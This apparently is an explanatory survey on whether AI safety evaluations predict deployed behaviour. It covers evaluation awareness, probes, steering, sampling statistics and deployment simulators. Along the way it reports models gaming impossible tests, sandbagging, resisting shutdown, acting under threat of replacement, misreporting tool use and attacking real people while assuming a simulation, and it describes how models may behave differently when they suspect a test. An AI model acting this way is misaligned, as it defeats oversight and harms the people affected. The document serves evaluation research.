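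| Passing ordinary coding tests | Follows the specification: fails impossible tests | Puts the tests first: passes them | GPT-5 passed 54% of the larger conflicting tasks; Claude Opus 5.5 passed none of the later small tasks |
| Passing impossible tests | Unsure of priorities: stops once they are clear | Puts the score above clear instructions: continues | 0 of 280 episodes on small tasks; about half of larger tasks for GPT-5 and o3 |
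| Resisting shutdown during a task | Wants to survive: also resists after the task | Wants to finish, or is unsure of priorities: complies after the task | Full compliance after the task in all three models |
| Scoring low to avoid losing knowledge | Protects itself: continues when the user's wishes are clear | Misreads the user: stops | R1 fell from 60.5% to 4.2%, o3 from 31.6% to 0% |
| Misconduct in an office scenario | Protects itself: acts under threat of replacement alone | Protects its goal: acts under goal conflict alone | Each pressure was enough for some models |

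## Whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in use

Testers built the situations used in the shutdown, coding and blackmail experiments. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well findings from an artificial setting hold in ordinary life. Findings about an agent may fail to hold in use because the agent noticed the test, the tester happened to pick an influential wording, users run a different version or harness, or users put the agent in situations the tester never tried.

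### When the agent suspects a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports results from tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. This figure does not show whether the model acted differently as a result. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), covers the AISI publication.

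Comparing runs with and without the suspicion would hardly help, because at a rate of 96%, only about 40 in a thousand runs lack it, and those 40 may be unusual in other ways. The tester has to change the level of suspicion deliberately and needs a way to detect it.

| Measure | Method | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated suspicion | A language model searches the agent's reasoning and messages for remarks about a test | Suspicion that the agent doesn't write down |
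| Direct question | The tester shows a model a trace and asks whether it comes from a test or from real use | Whether the agent would have considered this unasked |
| Internal probe | A probe looks for signs of a test in the agent's activations | Whether the agent uses the information |

These measures can give very different results. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of GPT-5.2 at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked separate copies of the model directly whether traces came from tests. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the traces from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. They often relied on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". During alignment tests, however, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its own reasoning that it might be in such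 a test in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between what probes detect and what models say in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe distinguished ordinary chats from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark showed no suspicion of being tested, and the probe's score for a question hardly predicted which responses would show it. Chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the probe may have partly detected those differences.

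Even among cases where a model says it is being tested, its behaviour can vary with what it says the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that, on a set of safety test questions, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries.

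#### Changing the suspicion and measuring conduct

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line to the prompt, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this work of a couple of days very tentative, and it covers one task. The line may also have told the model what the user cared about, as the auditor note may have done in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

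Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by steering the model, which means pushing its activations in a chosen direction, instead of changing the prompt. In an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the effect differed between models.

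Other researchers have edited the written reasoning instead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

A small effect from editing the text doesn't prove that awareness is harmless, because the model may still have the information behind a deleted remark. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use. They then suppressed every detectable remark about a test. The gap between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 in a smaller one. Because the researchers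 trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that models can adapt to tests without saying so, but not how common this is.

Anthropic has looked for silent adaptation in its own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. It is reasonable to ask for that estimate, because a model that cheats in 5% of runs whether or not it suspects a test is easier to predict than one that cheats in 1% of obvious tests and an unknown share of real tasks.

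An agent may also suspect it is being tested when its actions have real consequences. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation.

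### How many wordings a test needs

Rewording the task changed the price premiums in Buecheler and colleagues' experiment. In a study from the MATS research programme, Za, Panos and Cuhel found that the same instruction to be rational had opposite effects on different model families. Instructions can also create awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, eliminated this awareness even in capable models.

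The number of wordings a tester needs depends on how much the results vary between them. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the agent's rate across equally good wordings, and *d* the margin of error the tester will accept. With plenty of runs for each wording, the tester needs about

*k* ≥ (2*s*/*d*)²

wordings. If *s* is 10 percentage points and *d* is 5, that makes 16. The table shows what 1,600 runs can achieve if the agent cheats 40% of the time on average (an invented example).

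| Wordings | Runs of each | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 |
| 16 | 100 | 5.5 |
| 64 | 25 | 3.5 |

A tester can estimate *s* from a pilot with perhaps ten paraphrases. People who haven't seen the results should first check that the paraphrases mean the same thing, because a stricter instruction changes the condition being tested. To compare two agents, a tester should give both the same wordings and, for each wording, subtract one agent's rate from the other's. This removes a wording's effect if it is the same for both agents, but not if it pushes them in opposite directions, as the rationality instruction does.

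### A result belongs to one version in one harness

Both the model and the harness affect what an agent does. OpenAI's study shows how much the surrounding software can distort a forecast. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Their forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

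To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues used their test software to have GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the source of the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the software or its tools. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test software generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

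A new version of a model can also invalidate a result. Mentioning a benchmark made little difference to Fable 5.1's behaviour but a larger one to Fable 5.2's. Even a single version may behave differently over time. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during the deployment may explain part of this variation.

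Testers should therefore run the agent in the harness that users will have, and record the model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting and date with each result. After every update, they can repeat a small fixed set of scenarios. A clear change in the results is a reason to repeat the full test. Unchanged results are some reassurance, but the update may have affected something that the fixed set doesn't cover.

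### Why a thousand runs may say little about the next situation

Suppose a tester runs an agent 200 times in each of five scenarios, and it breaks a rule in 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 80% of the runs. The overall rate is 35%. If all 1,000 runs were independent, the typical error in that figure would be about 1.5 percentage points.

Runs in the same scenario share its features, so they are not independent. The five rates have a standard deviation of about 33 points, so the typical error in using their average to estimate the average across all such scenarios is 33/√5, or about 15 points. Ten runs, each in a different scenario, would give roughly the same precision. Spreading the 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios would reduce the error to about 3.5 points.

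Predicting the rate in one new scenario is harder than estimating an average. If all six scenarios are random draws from the same population, the sixth has a one-in-six chance of having the highest rate and the same chance of having the lowest. Its rate therefore has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the first five scenarios' range of 5% to 80%, which is too wide to be very useful for prediction. Running the first five scenarios more times would not change this chance. With 50 scenarios, the chance that the next one falls outside the observed range drops to 2 in 51, or about 4%.

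This calculation is optimistic, since testers usually write their scenarios and often vary a single template. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but AISI notes that it used only a limited number of scenarios and can't rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

A developer can draw random samples from users' real conversations, but a random sample is still likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if agents can delete files in 1% of real conversations, a tester could draw half the sample from those conversations and give that half a total weight of 1% in the final estimate.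 This works only if the tester knows which conversations are risky.

### Forecasts of behaviour in new games

Whether tests predict anything is itself a question that researchers can test, by making a forecast and comparing it with what the agent then does. Za and colleagues analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in strategic games. Their method needs only 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to forecast behaviour in scenarios it has not seen. They measured its accuracy by

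*R*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *y* is the observed behaviour, *ŷ* the forecast and *ȳ* the average of the observed values. *R*² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average. The method reached 0.51 on average and 0.70 at best.

An *R*² of 0.51 leaves 49% of the variance unexplained. If cooperation rates in the new games had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical forecast would be off by about 14 points, compared with 20 for guessing the average. That is a useful improvement from so few calibration scenarios. It doesn't contradict the example with five scenarios, because games have known payoffs and rules, and a forecaster can use what a new game shares with earlier ones instead of treating it as a random draw. The result doesn't show that behaviour in games predicts behaviour in a web shop or a codebase.

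### Comparisons with real use

Williams and colleagues made the more demanding comparison, between a model's behaviour in a test and its behaviour in deployment. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new, unreleased model write the next response. A language model checked these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its responses to real users. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

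Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which ones are common. Testing whether the method predicted changes in these rates is more informative.

| Test of the forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Direction of change, where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 84% correct |
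| The same, only for disallowed content | 92% correct, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts |
| GPT-5.4: closer than assuming the previous model's rate | 11 of 20 categories |
| The same, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 categories |

The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of no change. The GPT-5.4 results did not support it overall. Many rates barely changed from the previous model, and in those cases the old rate was hard to beat. The method was more useful for the categories that did change, although a developer can't know in advance which those will be.

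The same grader judged both the simulated and the real responses, so any misbehaviour it can't detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate. The study left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, and each forecast covered only a single response.

### Realistic simulators

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because a run may depend on files, websites and databases that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm the tester wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model produce the tools' responses. They gave the model the original trace, a copy of the code from the time of that trace, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

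To test the simulator, a judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation of OpenAI employees' programming sessions and asked to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. Both the judge and the simulator used GPT-5.4, so another model might detect flaws that they both miss.

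Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulator for testing whether models would sabotage safety research. They reconstructed the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used a language model to simulate the user and the tools. To check how realistic the simulator was, they summarised tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and ran those tasks in it. They then showed models a real trace and a simulated one and asked which was the test. The most accurate model, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, was right only 62% of the time.

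The models still recognised the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real use. The simulator was the same, so they must have recognised them from the task itself. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Souly and colleagues argue that this need not invalidate a test if the agent would meet the same tasks in real use, because it would be equally suspicious there. But many dangerous tasks are ones developers probably don't yet give to agents, so there are no records of real use to check this against.

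### Shared standards

Testers can't compare their figures without common definitions. In AISI's simulator, the language model that runs the test can rewind the conversation and try another approach, for instance after the agent remarks that it seems to be in a test. Suppose the agent makes no such remark on the second attempt. The suspicion rate is 0% if the tester counts only the last attempt, 50% if the tester averages over both, and 100% if a remark in either attempt counts. Souly and colleagues report the three figures separately.

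Developers could also use real traffic as a common reference point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions a test during safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except in evaluations of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Government institutes have also begun to discuss standards. In February 2026, AISI published an account of points of agreement and open questions in AI evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

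Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish their forecasts of misbehaviour before a release and the measured rates afterwards. Outsiders could make rougher forecasts from public records. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers have not tested whether public records would work equally well for agents that use tools.
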